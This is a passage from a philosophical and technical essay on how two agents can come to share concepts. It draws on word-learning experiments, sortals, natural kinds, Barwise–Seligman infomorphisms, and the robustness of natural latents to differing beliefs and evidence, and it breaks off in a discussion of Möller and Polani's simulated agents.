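The effect is therefore real in this task, but it may not show that people do Bayesian calculations. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed existing data and found that the number of examples and their timing each made a difference. His alternative model builds one meaning from the features of the objects and revises it with each new example, without comparing a list of meanings. It also produces narrower meanings after three Dalmatians. *When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011) also raises doubts about the Bayesian explanation, because it found that children who knew more about the categories showed less of the effect. One would expect a better list of meanings to strengthen the effect, if anything.

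The effect also seems to be weaker when learning is more like everyday life. Wang and Trueswell (2019), in *Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences*, taught 32 children words through a series of separate naming events. The children strongly preferred the meaning "dog" even when they had heard the word used only for Dalmatians. They chose the narrow meaning when they were also learning a contrasting word, and in a second experiment some did so after hearing "It's a kind of dog." Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell (2017), in *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, found little of the effect in adults who saw the examples in separate situations.

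A learner's beliefs about the speaker matter too. If the learner chooses three Dalmatians and the speaker only says whether each is a fep, the odds stay at 1 to 9, because the learner's own choice explains why all three are Dalmatians. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank pooled five experiments and confirmed that people generalise more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher picks the examples, though the effect was smaller than Xu and Tenenbaum had reported. We would expect this if learning a word is a kind of coordination, in which the teacher chooses examples for the learner and the learner knows it.

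### Are some classes easier to mean?

This leaves open why different learners should start with similar lists. Lewis later offered one answer in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he argues that some properties are more natural than others. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, perhaps mass and charge. The longer the definition another property needs in those terms, the less natural it is. A more natural property is more eligible to be what a word means. If green and grue both fit everything people have said about emeralds using the word "green", the word refers to green because green is more natural. Philosophers call this idea *reference magnetism*.

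This standard is attractive because it doesn't depend on anyone's culture or eyesight, so two strangers share it before they meet. But it is hard to apply, because nobody can write out "blue" or "stout" in the language of physics. It may also give the wrong answer in the bar. Alcohol is a simple molecule, whereas "blue" depends on the peculiarities of human eyes, so strength is probably the more natural way to sort drinks. Lewis could reply that the way people use a word also counts, and that people use colour words for colours. But one pointing gesture shows very little about how a word is used.

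A more basic difficulty is that the bartender serves whatever he thinks the customer means. Even if naturalness determines what a word refers to, it helps the two coordinate only if they both also tend to pick out natural classes, and that tendency needs a separate explanation.

### Regions in a shared space

In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors models how minds represent similarity by treating objects as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness and size, with similar things close together. He proposes that natural concepts are *convex* regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. A learner who sees a pale grey and a dark grey given the same name can then apply that name to every grey between them. One way to get such regions is to give each word a typical example and assign every point to the word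 whose example is nearest.

Warglien and Gärdenfors, in *Semantics, Conceptual Spaces, and the Meeting of Minds* (2013), use convexity to argue that there is at least one meaning on which a speaker and a listener agree. For example, Otto describes a shade of grey, x, on a scale from 0 for white to 1 for black, and Iris pictures the shade f(x). She can't picture anything lighter than white or darker than black, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, so that small changes in Otto's shade make only small changes in hers, its curve must meet the line f(x) = x somewhere. At that point, Iris pictures exactly the shade Otto means. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to any bounded convex space that includes its edges.

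The theorem guarantees less agreement than it seems to. It would still hold if Iris had "light" and "dark" the wrong way round, so that f(x) = 1 − x. The two would then agree about the grey exactly halfway along the scale but misunderstand each other about every other shade. Repeating the mapping wouldn't lead them to the fixed point either, since 0.2 becomes 0.8 and then 0.2 again.

The argument also needs Iris and Otto to have the same space. Convexity depends on the choice of dimensions, and grue could be a convex region if the dimensions were strange enough. Some useful classes aren't convex even in the obvious dimensions. For example, churring males and silent females are far apart in a space of sounds, with plenty of other birds in between. For colours, sizes and shapes, shared senses may make people's spaces similar enough for the proposal to work.

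### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents can also reach a shared code by trial and error. Lewis's *Convention* describes a sexton who sees whether soldiers are coming by land or by sea and hangs one lantern or two to tell Paul Revere. The two men succeed if Revere prepares for the right route. They can use "one if by land, two if by sea" or the reverse, since either code works perfectly.

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms studies how players could arrive at one of these codes without prior agreement. Suppose the sexton and Revere start by choosing at random, play repeatedly, and become more likely to repeat whatever has just worked. Chance successes soon favour one code, which makes further successes more likely. Argiento and colleagues proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that a simple version of this process leads to a perfect code with probability 1 when there are two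 equally likely routes. With more routes, or routes that aren't equally likely, the players can get stuck using one signal for two routes.

This process takes far too many rounds to explain how someone learns a word from one example, though it could explain how a community acquired the habits that make such learning possible. But the sexton and Revere already distinguish land from sea, so the game only gives them names for classes they both have.

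Games with many possible situations and few signals come closer to explaining the classes. In *Voronoi Languages* (2011), Jäger, Metzger and Riedel study players who do better the closer the listener's guess is to what the speaker saw. Efficient codes then divide the space into convex regions, whereas Gärdenfors had to assume convexity. On the scale of greys, with two words and every shade equally common, the best code splits the scale in the middle, and the listener guesses 0.25 for one word and 0.75 for the other. If one word covered the middle half and the other covered both ends, the best guess would be 0.5 for both words, so hearing them would not help the listener.

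The best boundary also depends on how often people see each shade. If dark greys were much more common than light ones, the best code would divide the dark end more finely. Two communities with identical eyesight and equally good codes could therefore put the boundary in different places.

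## What does a class carry besides its members?

When Paul Revere sees the sexton's signal of two lanterns, he learns that the soldiers are coming by sea. He knows that they will need boats and somewhere to land, so he can also work out which roads to watch.

Suppose Iris wants to give Otto the class "nightjar", and hands him a list of the leg-ring numbers of every nightjar on the heath. The list has exactly the right members, but Otto can't use it to decide whether two songs came from one bird, whether a bird that arrives next week is a nightjar, or where to look for nests. For these tasks he needs a type-carrying class, from which he also learns what sort of thing the class applies to and what follows from membership.

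### One bird or thirty songs?

A *sortal* is, roughly, a term that comes with a way to tell one thing of its kind from another and to recognise the same one again. John Locke coined the word in 1690, and the philosopher Peter Strawson revived it in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* notes that philosophers have since used it for several different ideas, but most agree that "horse" and "book" are sortals and that "red" and "cold" aren't.

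Sortals matter most obviously for counting. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that the same object can be one pack of cards or 52 cards. Quine's example is "shoe", "pair of shoes" and "footwear", which all apply to the same leather. Ten shoes are five pairs, but "footwear" gives no number. "Red thing" may not give one either, since half of a red ball is also a red thing, and so is half of that half.

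Suppose Otto records thirty songs in a night. They could come from thirty birds or from three, and he can't tell which if he only has a rule for telling churrs from other sounds. He also needs to know that a nightjar is a single body that flies from perch to perch, so two songs from opposite ends of the heath at the same moment must come from two birds. If he had taken "nightjar" to mean a burst of song, he would still have answered correctly whenever Iris asked whether there was a nightjar about, and they would discover the misunderstanding only when she asked how many there were.

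Counting would also separate rabbits from rabbit stages, since someone who watches one rabbit for a minute sees many stages. But Quine's linguist would first have to work out which of the speaker's words stand for numbers.

In *Sameness and Substance Renewed*, Wiggins argues that sortals matter for identity as well as for counting. According to a review of the 2001 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he claims that whenever a is b, there is some sortal f such that a is the same f as b. For example, if the bird on the gatepost tonight is the one that sat there last night, then it is the same f for some sortal f, presumably "nightjar".

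The philosopher Peter Geach had claimed more, namely that a can be the same f as b but a different g. Suppose a sculptor melts down a statue of Lincoln and casts the metal as a statue of Caesar. For Geach, this is the same bronze but a different statue. Wiggins rejects the idea because of Leibniz's Law, the principle that if a is b, then whatever is true of a is true of b. The argument runs roughly as follows:

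1. Suppose that a, the first statue, is b, the second, because they are the same bronze.
2. It is true of a that it is the same statue as a.
3. By Leibniz's Law, it is also true of b that it is the same statue as a.
4. So a and b can't be different statues.

The usual solution is that the bronze makes up each statue in turn without being identical to either. An art dealer and a scrap merchant can then give opposite answers to "Is it the same one?" and both be right, because the dealer means the statue and the merchant means the lump of bronze. Either can learn to tell whether the other's object survives being melted down.

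Some sortals also determine when a thing ceases to exist. "Kitten" stops applying when the animal grows up, but the animal survives, so philosophers call "kitten" a phase sortal and "cat" a substance sortal. A receiver who mistook "nestling" for a substance sortal would think that all the nestlings on the heath cease to exist every summer and a similar number of new birds replace them.

Wiggins's theory leaves some questions about sortals open. He accepts that some sortals settle questions of identity without making counting possible. For example, the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite answer to how many crowns are on his head. Wiggins also rests his account on "ultimate" sortals, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never gives a clear example of one. Two of his favourite terms, "elm" and "frog", don't name species. So people who accept the theory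 could still disagree about which sortal is basic for a given bird.

They may not need the theory to track the same things. The psychologist Fei Xu thinks that infants start with one very general sortal, "physical object", meaning a bounded, coherent, three-dimensional thing that moves as a whole. Her critics reply that infants may just track things by location and movement, without any concept, as cats and dogs can. On either account, people would pick out the same moving bodies on the heath before they shared any word for them.

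Word learning seems to build on this. Massimi (2022), in *Perspectival Realism*, describes work by the psychologist Ellen Markman and her collaborators, who found that children aged 18 to 24 months take a new word to mean a whole object, such as a rabbit, rather than its ears or tail. By age three or four, they extend the word to other things of the same kind but not to things merely associated with it, such as carrots. These findings support the linguist's guess that "gavagai" meant a whole rabbit.

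Iris knows much more about nightjars than how to count them. Wiggins distinguishes the concept *horse* from a person's conception of it. To have an adequate conception, someone must be able to recognise horses, know what it would take for something to be a horse, and know enough about what horses are like. Iris and Otto can therefore have different conceptions of the same concept.

Wiggins also thinks the best definition of a natural kind points to an example. Something is a water vole if it is relevantly similar to *that* animal, where the animal's nature partly determines which similarities are relevant. Someone who learns the class this way can expect its members to share features that nobody has found yet.

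### Sharks, dolphins and four-year-olds

Children seem to have such expectations before they know any biology. In *Categories and induction in young children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986), an experimenter showed four-year-olds a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark. The shark looked like the dolphin, but she called it a "fish". She told the children that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that the dolphin pops above the water, then asked how the shark breathes.

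The main test had 20 sets of pictures like this one. Adults rated the similarity of the pictures on a scale from 1 to 7, and confirmed that the pairs with the same name looked less alike (2.46 on average) than the lookalikes (5.49). Further tests changed the names, the questions or the facts the children heard. Guessing would give 50% in every row of the table.

| What the children had to judge | Children | Answers that followed the category |
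|---|---|---|
| Facts such as how an animal breathes, when name and looks conflicted | 19 | 68% |
| The same, after hearing that both answers were good and they should pick the best | 18 | 73% |
| The same kind of facts, when name and looks agreed | 20 | 88% |
| The same questions, without hearing any facts first | 20 | 53% |
| Similar facts, with "rabbit" and "bunny" instead of one shared name | 16 | 63% |
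| Which coloured dot to put on a picture | 16 | 57% |
| Facts that depend on physical features, such as weight | 20 | 49% |

In the first two rows, 16 of the 37 children consistently followed the category, and none consistently followed appearance. Adults also tended to follow the category when given harder facts. In one problem, Gelman and Markman told students about the hearts of a flamingo and a bat, then asked about a blackbird that looked more like the bat. The 20 students followed the category in 86% of such problems.

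The children also seem to have known that a class doesn't support every inference. On questions about properties such as weight, which a shark and a tropical fish needn't share, their average was no better than guessing. But of the 20 children, four consistently went by looks, four consistently went by the category even though it was a poor guide, and the rest followed no clear rule. The test with coloured dots is weaker evidence than it first appears, because 57% is very close to the 63% for "rabbit" and "bunny", and each figure comes from only 16 children.

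The experiment is a good model of receiving a class from someone else. The children learned that the shark was a fish from one word an adult said, and they used that word to predict something they couldn't see. Susan Carey, another psychologist, found that children's predictions also depend on what sort of thing they are judging. She showed children aged four to ten a mechanical monkey that banged cymbals, and all but one of her groups denied that it could breathe, eat or have babies, even though it looked like a monkey.

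By contrast, *When Looks Are Everything* found that children aged four and five who had learned new categories of made-up animals used what they had learned when sorting the animals, but ignored it when predicting a hidden property. Perhaps four years of experience had taught the children that they could rely on "fish", while they had no such experience with the invented categories. That would fit the view in *Child categorization* (Gelman and Meyer, 2010) that early categories combine commonsense theories with simple similarity. It would also mean that children need more than a shared name to expect the members of a class to share hidden properties.

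Gelman and Markman tested only natural categories such as fish and gold, so their results can't show whether children treat these differently from chairs or socks.

### Types one way, tokens the other

*Information Flow* (Barwise and Seligman, 1997) gives a mathematical account of how one thing can carry information about another. It starts with a *classification*, which consists of *tokens* (the things to classify), *types* (the labels for classifying them), and a relation that determines which tokens are of which types. Iris's classification has birds as tokens, and its types include "nightjar" and "male". Otto's has recordings as tokens, and its types include "churring" and "male's voice".

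To connect the two classifications, one needs a pair of maps that run in opposite directions:

- The *type map*, f^, takes each of Iris's types to one of Otto's. It takes "nightjar" to "churring" and "male" to "male's voice".
- The *token map*, fᵛ, takes each of Otto's recordings to the bird that made it.

The token map has to run from recordings to birds because each recording has exactly one bird behind it, while a bird may have several recordings or none. The pair is an *infomorphism* if, for every recording r and every one of Iris's types T,

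fᵛ(r) is of type T if and only if r is of type f^(T)

In other words, it must make no difference whether one asks Iris's question about the bird or Otto's question about the recording. Suppose the heath has two male nightjars, A and B, a silent female nightjar, and a female tawny owl. Otto has three recordings:

| Recording | Bird | Bird is a nightjar | Recording is churring | Bird is male | Recording is of a male's voice |
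|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | Male B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Owl | no | no | no | no |

The two nightjar columns match in every row, and so do the two columns about males. The maps therefore form an infomorphism. The next night, Otto records male A again, but this time the bird gives a short flight call instead of its song:

| Recording | Bird | Bird is a nightjar | Recording is churring | Bird is male | Recording is of a male's voice |
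|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | Male B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Owl | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | Male A | yes | **no** | yes | yes |

Recording 4 breaks the condition because it records a nightjar but not churring. Otto can repair the connection by mapping "nightjar" to "churring or flight call". To do that he has to learn which calls a nightjar makes, so accepting Iris's class means changing his own.

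The condition matters because it preserves inferences. Every male on this heath happens to be a nightjar. By the first table, Otto can conclude that every recording of a male's voice is churring. With any infomorphism, a rule "every T is a U" that holds for birds carries over to recordings in this way:

1. Take any recording of type f^(T).
2. By the condition, the bird that made it is a T.
3. By the rule, that bird is also a U.
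4. By the condition again, the recording is of type f^(U).

In the second table the conclusion is false, because recording 4 is of a male's voice but isn't churring.

Inferences don't always carry over in the other direction. In the first table, every churring recording is of a male's voice. Translated back, this becomes "every nightjar is male", which is false because of the silent female. Otto has no recording of her, so nothing in his classification conflicts with the rule. The rule would be safe to translate back if he had recorded every bird on the heath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* gives a similar example, an air traffic controller who has used only one brand of monitor. His rules may be true of every monitor he has seen but false of other brands, and they leave out everything that depends on a monitor's electronics.

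A class can pass the test without being useful. If Iris's only type were "bird" and Otto's only type were "sound made by a bird", the maps would form an infomorphism, but neither Iris nor Otto would learn anything from it.

Barwise and Seligman use a pair of infomorphisms to explain how one part of a system can carry information about another. In the Encyclopedia's example of a radar system, each monitoring situation has a screen and a plane as parts. If the dot goes up whenever the plane flies north, the screen and the plane carry information about each other. In the valley with a recorder and a camera, each night corresponds to a monitoring situation, and its parts are one recording and one photograph. A rule that holds every night, such as "this song goes with that plumage", connects the two.

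The rule can't have exceptions, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows small errors. Seligman extended the theory to probabilities in 2014, but a rule's exceptions must still have a total probability of zero.

What a signal conveys also depends on what its receiver already knows. Bremer and Cohnitz (2002), in *Information Flow and Situation Semantics*, propose that a signal carries a piece of information for someone only if that person can infer it from the signal and their prior knowledge together, but not from their prior knowledge alone. A churr therefore conveys "there is a male about" to Otto, but not to someone who has never heard a nightjar, nor to Iris if she is already watching the bird sing.

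### Observables as a type signature

In an online discussion of natural latents, one reader suggested that the observables, X₁ to Xₙ, act as a latent's "type signature", the programming term for a description of a function's input and output types. The reader reasoned that the observables and the agent's probabilities for them together determine a latent. Both agents can access the observables in the world, but the probabilities are internal and may be too complicated to share. The reader conceded that sharing the signature isn't enough to share the latent, because the discussion had begun with two agents whose predictions about the same observables were close by one measure but whose latents were very different.

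The suggestion still describes part of what a receiver needs. If Iris tells Otto that her class concerns a recording and a photograph of one bird, he knows what sort of evidence bears on it and can ignore the goats. But "species" and "individual male" both fit that signature, so he can't tell from it which one she means. In Barwise and Seligman's terms, Iris and Otto have roughly agreed on their tokens but not on their types or on the rules that connect them.

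The signature also depends on a sortal. The valley example assumed that the recorder and the camera capture the same male each night. If the camera instead photographed whichever bird flew past next, the photographs would be paired with different recordings, and the singer's species might no longer explain anything about the feathers. Iris and Otto therefore can't specify their observables without agreeing on what counts as the same bird.

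### Which classes support inferences?

Barwise and Seligman leave the question of which regularities the world contains to specialists, such as ornithologists for the movements of birds and astronomers for lights in the night sky. Philosophers who study natural kinds ask more generally why some classes have regularities behind them and others don't. Their answers also bear on whether separate agents should end up with the same classes.

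John Stuart Mill noticed in 1843 that the members of some kinds share a seemingly endless number of properties. Gelman and Markman illustrate this with giraffes, which share a diet, a life expectancy and a gestation period as well as a long neck. We don't expect to discover nearly as much that socks have in common. Barberousse, Longy and colleagues (2020), in *Natural kinds*, contrast water with gifts. If you know that a liquid is water, you can infer that it boils above 100°C when salted, but if you know that something is a gift, you can infer hardly anything else about it.

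Mill's view gives good reason to expect agents to converge on rich kinds, because they can reach the same kind from different properties. Suppose two species are equally common, and each of their visible or audible features points to the right species 90% of the time, independently of the others. If Iris classifies birds by one feature and Otto by another, they will agree on about 82% of birds. If each goes by the majority of three features, they will agree on about 95%, and with five features each, about 98%. But richness doesn't determine which level they settle on, since "nightjar", "bird" and "animal" are all rich kinds.

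Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke proposed that the members of a natural kind share an essence, which for gold is having atomic number 79. Like Lewis's naturalness, an essence doesn't depend on the observer, so any two agents who investigated gold far enough should reach the same class. An agent who doesn't know chemistry might still include fool's gold. The view works much better for elements than for species, because cats don't all share a microscopic composition that makes them cats.

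In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine asked why people's inborn sense of which things are alike should be any guide to nature. He answered that natural selection had favored creatures whose sense of similarity led to good predictions, while the others tended to die out. If he was right, we should expect people to mostly agree about which things are alike, and other animals with similar needs may agree with them. We have much less reason to expect agreement from creatures whose survival depended on different predictions.

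Even for people, it explains only the simpler classes. Massimi points out that telling edible brown mushrooms from poisonous ones is a different task from arriving at the 14,695 accepted names of fungi in the University of Oslo's herbarium.

Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds, from the 1990s, became the most widely accepted, according to Barberousse and colleagues. Boyd thinks of a natural kind as a *homeostatic property cluster*, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a nightjar that can't sing is still a nightjar. For nightjars, the mechanism might include common descent and breeding with their own kind. An agent who knows some of the properties can infer others because the same mechanism is responsible for them all.

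Matthew Slater argued in 2015 that a cluster can support inference without the mechanism, as long as it is stable enough that a thing with some of the properties very likely has the rest. This seems right about inference, since people relied on the properties of gold long before anyone could explain them. Some examples are also awkward for Boyd's account. Barberousse and colleagues mention acids, which chemists treat as a kind although they seem to be united by what they do in reactions.

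The two views differ more about whether agents will converge on the same classes. The nightjars of the *macrurus* complex form one stable cluster for someone who works with skins and six for someone who works with songs. Slater's view seems to allow both answers, so it predicts agreement only between agents who can observe similar properties. Boyd's view gives a reason to prefer the six, because the birds recognise one another by song, which therefore probably helps to keep the groups apart. So two agents who want to know why the properties go together should be more likely to agree than two who only want to predict them. But mechanisms also exist at several levels, and whatever mechanism makes male nightjars alike picks out a different class.

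John Dupré thinks there are many equally good ways to classify the same things, a view he calls promiscuous realism. Barberousse and colleagues take up his examples of "lily" and "cedar", which match no category in modern botany but support many correct inferences. Western red cedar belongs to the cypress family and the cedar of Lebanon to the pine family, but a carpenter can expect both to have fragrant, rot-resistant wood. A botanist learns more from knowing which family each tree belongs to.

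On Dupré's view, agents will converge on the same classes if they want to know the same things, and otherwise may not. Even when they don't, they can learn each other's classes, since the carpenter's class is just as real as the botanist's. Kuhn's no-overlap principle would keep the two classes from sharing a vocabulary, but plenty of carpenters presumably know some botany. Still, Dupré's view makes it risky to assume that a stranger's most useful class is the same as one's own.

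Massimi holds that natural kinds are groupings of *phenomena* that people have identified over history and can keep revising. Phenomena, in her sense, are regular events for which people can infer what would happen in other circumstances, such as how the spectrum of sodium would change in a weak magnetic field. Her example is the small alpine flower *Linnaea borealis*. One group of specialists studies the shape of its stem, another its chemistry, and another whether the plant in the Dolomites is the same kind as the one in Alaska. Local people may know whether it is poisonous. Each community has its own evidence, and the kind comes from combining their findings.

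Massimi's view suggests that communities' kinds should become more alike once they exchange findings, provided that the phenomena hold up under each other's methods. This prediction is weaker than Boyd's because it doesn't say that isolated communities will arrive at the same kinds, but one could test it by comparing communities before and after contact. If they already agreed before they met, the history that Massimi emphasises would have mattered less than she thinks.

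Ian Hacking drew attention to classes that change the people in them. People can learn how others classify them and change how they behave or think of themselves, whereas nightjars don't sing differently when Iris renames them. Experts then have to revise the class, and the process can start again. Hacking called this *looping*, and one of his main examples was multiple personality. Diagnoses became far more common in the United States after 1970, and patients came to report many more personalities than earlier patients did.

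Looping makes convergence depend on when agents learned the class. Two clinicians who learned this class twenty years apart could expect different things of a patient even if they studied equally carefully. Looping can also bring agents together, because a description becomes more accurate as people start to live up to it. In either case, someone who passes on such a class may change what is true of its members just by making it better known.

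## How far can agents' beliefs, evidence and aims differ before sharing fails?

Dupré's carpenter and botanist can agree about every fact about cedars and still sort them differently, because they want to know different things. Agents can also differ in what they believe and what they can observe. The theorem on natural latents allows little difference of either kind, since Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents make exactly the same predictions about the same observations.

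### A million-bit channel

Wentworth's post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) considers agents whose predictions are only approximately the same. In its example, a million random bits, X₁, go into a channel and a million bits, X₂, come out. X₂ is a copy of X₁ if the channel works, and random and independent of X₁ if it is broken.

Suppose Iris is nearly sure that the channel works and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, to its being broken. Otto has the same two hypotheses with the probabilities swapped. Iris then gives an intact message about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Otto gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is therefore about 50 bits in either direction.

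Each of them has a natural latent that is almost perfect:

- Iris can use the message. It explains everything the two ends have in common, and either end reveals it unless the channel is broken. The error is about a million bits times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit.
- Otto can use an empty latent, one that always has the same value. Anyone can compute it, and it leaves only about a billionth of a bit of expected agreement between the two ends unexplained.

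Iris's latent contains a million bits about the channel and Otto's contains none. With an N-bit channel and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the divergence is about M bits, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, and the latents differ by N bits. N can be far larger than M while the errors stay too small to notice. So a small divergence between agents does not guarantee that their natural latents are similar.

One of the three ways Wentworth suggests to repair the theory is to measure the difference between agents differently, since Iris and Otto disagree completely about what will probably happen. He is reluctant to give up the divergence, though, because it fits well with the rest of information theory and with thermodynamics.

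Another is to require a particular kind of natural latent, which an agent constructs by *resampling*. For each observation, the agent draws a random replacement from its model's probabilities given the other observations. Iris's replacements nearly always reproduce the message, while Otto's are nearly always noise. Their latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the channel. But if both agents were given the same value of the latent, their conclusions about the channel would differ by only about 100 bits on average. If both replacements were the same million-bit string, for example, even Otto would conclude that the channel had carried that string. In July 2024 Wentworth added a proof that some bound of this kind always holds, but the bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, and he calls it mediocre.

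The last suggestion is to assume that the world has one true distribution and that both agents look for latents that are natural under it. This avoids the problem by assuming that neither agent is badly wrong.

Several readers doubted that the theory needed repair. Suppose neuroscientists have two rival theories of the brain, and a short paper reports an experiment that decides between them. The paper may contain very little information compared with a brain, but it should change how its readers divide the brain into parts. Iris and Otto are in a similar position, so it would be strange if they had the same concepts.

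One reader also questioned whether a sensible agent would look for a single latent that covers both hypotheses. Iris and Otto could each keep the hypotheses separate, with the message as the latent if the channel works and no latent if it doesn't. They would then share all their concepts and disagree only about which ones apply. This seems the best answer to the counterexample, but it requires agents to keep track of hypotheses they consider almost impossible.

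### What one more message would do

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agents who start with different beliefs and then watch the same stream of events. If Iris gives a positive probability to everything Otto thinks possible, Otto can be certain that their predictions will eventually merge. If the reverse is also true, Iris can be certain of it too.

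Merging here means that the *total variation distance* between the agents' predictions shrinks to zero. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same future event, including events that depend on the whole future.

The proof tracks the ratio between the probabilities the two agents gave to everything seen so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio settles to a positive number. Once it has settled, new events hardly ever surprise one agent more than the other, so their predictions must be nearly the same.

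QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates this with a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias. After 600 flips, their probabilities of heads on the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. But the total variation distance has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, because they would still bet differently on the exact long-run share of heads. By QuantEcon's approximation, reducing the distance to 0.05 would take about 14,000 flips.

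The channel is much easier to learn about. Suppose both agents think that it either always works or never does.

| What they see at both ends | Iris's odds that it works | Otto's odds that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2⁵⁰ to 1 | 1 to 2⁵⁰ |
| The first 100 bits match | 2¹⁵⁰ to 1 | 2⁵⁰ to 1 |
| All million bits match | 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁵⁰ to 1 | 2⁹⁹⁹'⁹⁵⁰ to 1 |
| Any bit differs | none | none |

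Each matching bit doubles the odds that the channel works, because a broken channel would match only half the time. A hundred matching bits would make Otto as confident as Iris was at the start, and a single wrong bit would make Iris agree with Otto. In either case they can then use the same latent, so the counterexample works only for agents who have never compared the channel's two ends.

The problem would last if the agents thought the channel worked or failed at random, independently for each message. Otto could then see a thousand messages arrive intact and still give the next one a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of doing so. Both agents think any finite record is possible, but over an endless sequence, Iris is sure that almost all the messages will arrive intact and Otto is sure that almost none will. This violates the theorem's condition, and their predictions never merge.

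Nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar latents. Suppose Iris is sure that the channel is broken and Otto gives it one chance in a thousand of working. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001, but Otto expects the two ends to share about 1,000 bits on average, while Iris expects them to share none. The more information the two ends could share, the closer the agents' predictions have to be for their latents to be similar.

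### Replacing probabilities with descriptions

In an online discussion in 2024, Wentworth claimed that Solomonoff inductors, like the two strangers in the bar, don't have this problem. An inductor's starting beliefs, its *universal prior*, depend on its programming language. According to Wentworth, the difference between two inductors' priors, in bits, only adds to the error in each approximation. For Iris and Otto, that would be roughly 50 bits out of a million.

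He did not prove this claim in the discussion, and no full proof seems to be public. The standard part of the argument is that, as in the bar, changing the language lengthens a description by at most the length of a translating program.

Another reader objected that this avoids the problem instead of solving it, because both inductors have already seen the same data. The objection seems right, since how likely the inductors thought a match was no longer matters once they have seen both strings. The message is a natural latent for both inductors if the strings match, and for neither if the strings are unrelated. The result therefore helps agents who disagreed before they saw the evidence, but not agents who haven't seen it yet.

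### Two cameras in one room

Agents can agree on all the probabilities and still see different things. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) describes Alice and Bob watching the same room through cameras in opposite corners. In a discussion of the companion post, *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026), the room contains an elephant, and Alice sees its front while Bob sees its back. Explaining everything the two pictures have in common would require the elephant's exact position, which neither picture fully reveals.

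Let X₁ be Alice's picture, X₂ Bob's, and Λ any concept that they might try to share. The part of Λ out of Alice's reach is whatever Bob's picture would add to her knowledge of it, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), and the same goes for Bob. For any probabilities at all, the two missing parts add up to

[I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂)] + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The bracketed term is the information the concept contains beyond what the pictures share. The last term is the agreement between the pictures that the concept doesn't explain. A richer concept increases the bracketed term, and a poorer one increases the last term.

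The table gives the complexity of the simplest concept that explains all the agreement between two views. The exact value is known when each view is a single measurement and the two follow a joint normal distribution.

| Correlation between the views | Bits the views share | Bits of the concept that each observer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0.46 |
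| 0.99 | 2.83 | 0.50 |
| 1 | no limit | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, each observer lacks more bits than the two views share, so the concept is hardly worth having. At 0.99, each observer lacks more bits than at 0.5, but the loss matters much less because the views share much more. The loss never exceeds half a bit, which is also how much information about the bias was missing from each of Carol's batches of coin flips.

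Alice and Bob can reduce the information each of them lacks by using a concept that explains slightly less of their agreement. At a correlation of 0.8, leaving 0.05 bits of agreement unexplained reduces the missing information from 0.42 bits to 0.26. But they can't eliminate both kinds of error, and the best compromise at that correlation still leaves about 0.16 bits of each.

These losses apply to quantities that vary smoothly. If Alice and Bob are both certain that the animal is an elephant, they share that class without loss. The post suggests this may be part of why minds use discrete categories.

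Alice and Bob know how their pictures are related, but agents who learned from different data may not know how theirs are. Suppose Iris has studied museum skins and a set of films, and Otto has studied sound recordings and the same films. They can both learn any class that the films reveal. But if Iris has a class based on the moult of the inner wing feathers, which only the skins show, Otto has no variable for it. Before she can report its value to him, she has to show him some skins, and she may not know which of her concepts he lacks. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns agents who start with the same beliefs and receive different information, but it assumes that they can both name the event in question.

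### The same facts in different groups

Agents can have identical evidence and beliefs but divide the evidence into different variables. Suppose that every night Iris and Otto receive four facts from the heath: the type of song heard at dusk and at dawn, and the colour of a bird photographed at each time. The same male always sings at both times, so the song types match. The camera catches passing birds at random, so the colours are unrelated to each other or to the songs.

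Iris groups the facts by time. Her two observations are "dusk" and "dawn", and the song type is a natural latent between them. Otto groups the facts by instrument. His two observations are "sounds" and "pictures", which have nothing in common, so his natural latent is empty.

Otto could easily work out the song type, since it is in his data twice, but his way of grouping the facts gives him no reason to form the concept. If Iris asks him to compare dusk with dawn, he will find the song type immediately. For agents like these, explaining which observations to compare may be more useful than describing the concept.

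### Sixteen symbols for a small world

In *Emergence of common concepts, symmetries and conformity in agent groups*, Möller and Polani (2023) studied how much concepts vary when nearly everything else is the same. Each simulated agent starts on one of 121 squares of a grid and can move one square at a time. It has a sensor with four settings that points towards a source at the centre, and a memory with only a few states. They searched for *controllers*, the rules for moving and updating memory, that make the memory hold as much information as possible after 15 steps about the starting square.

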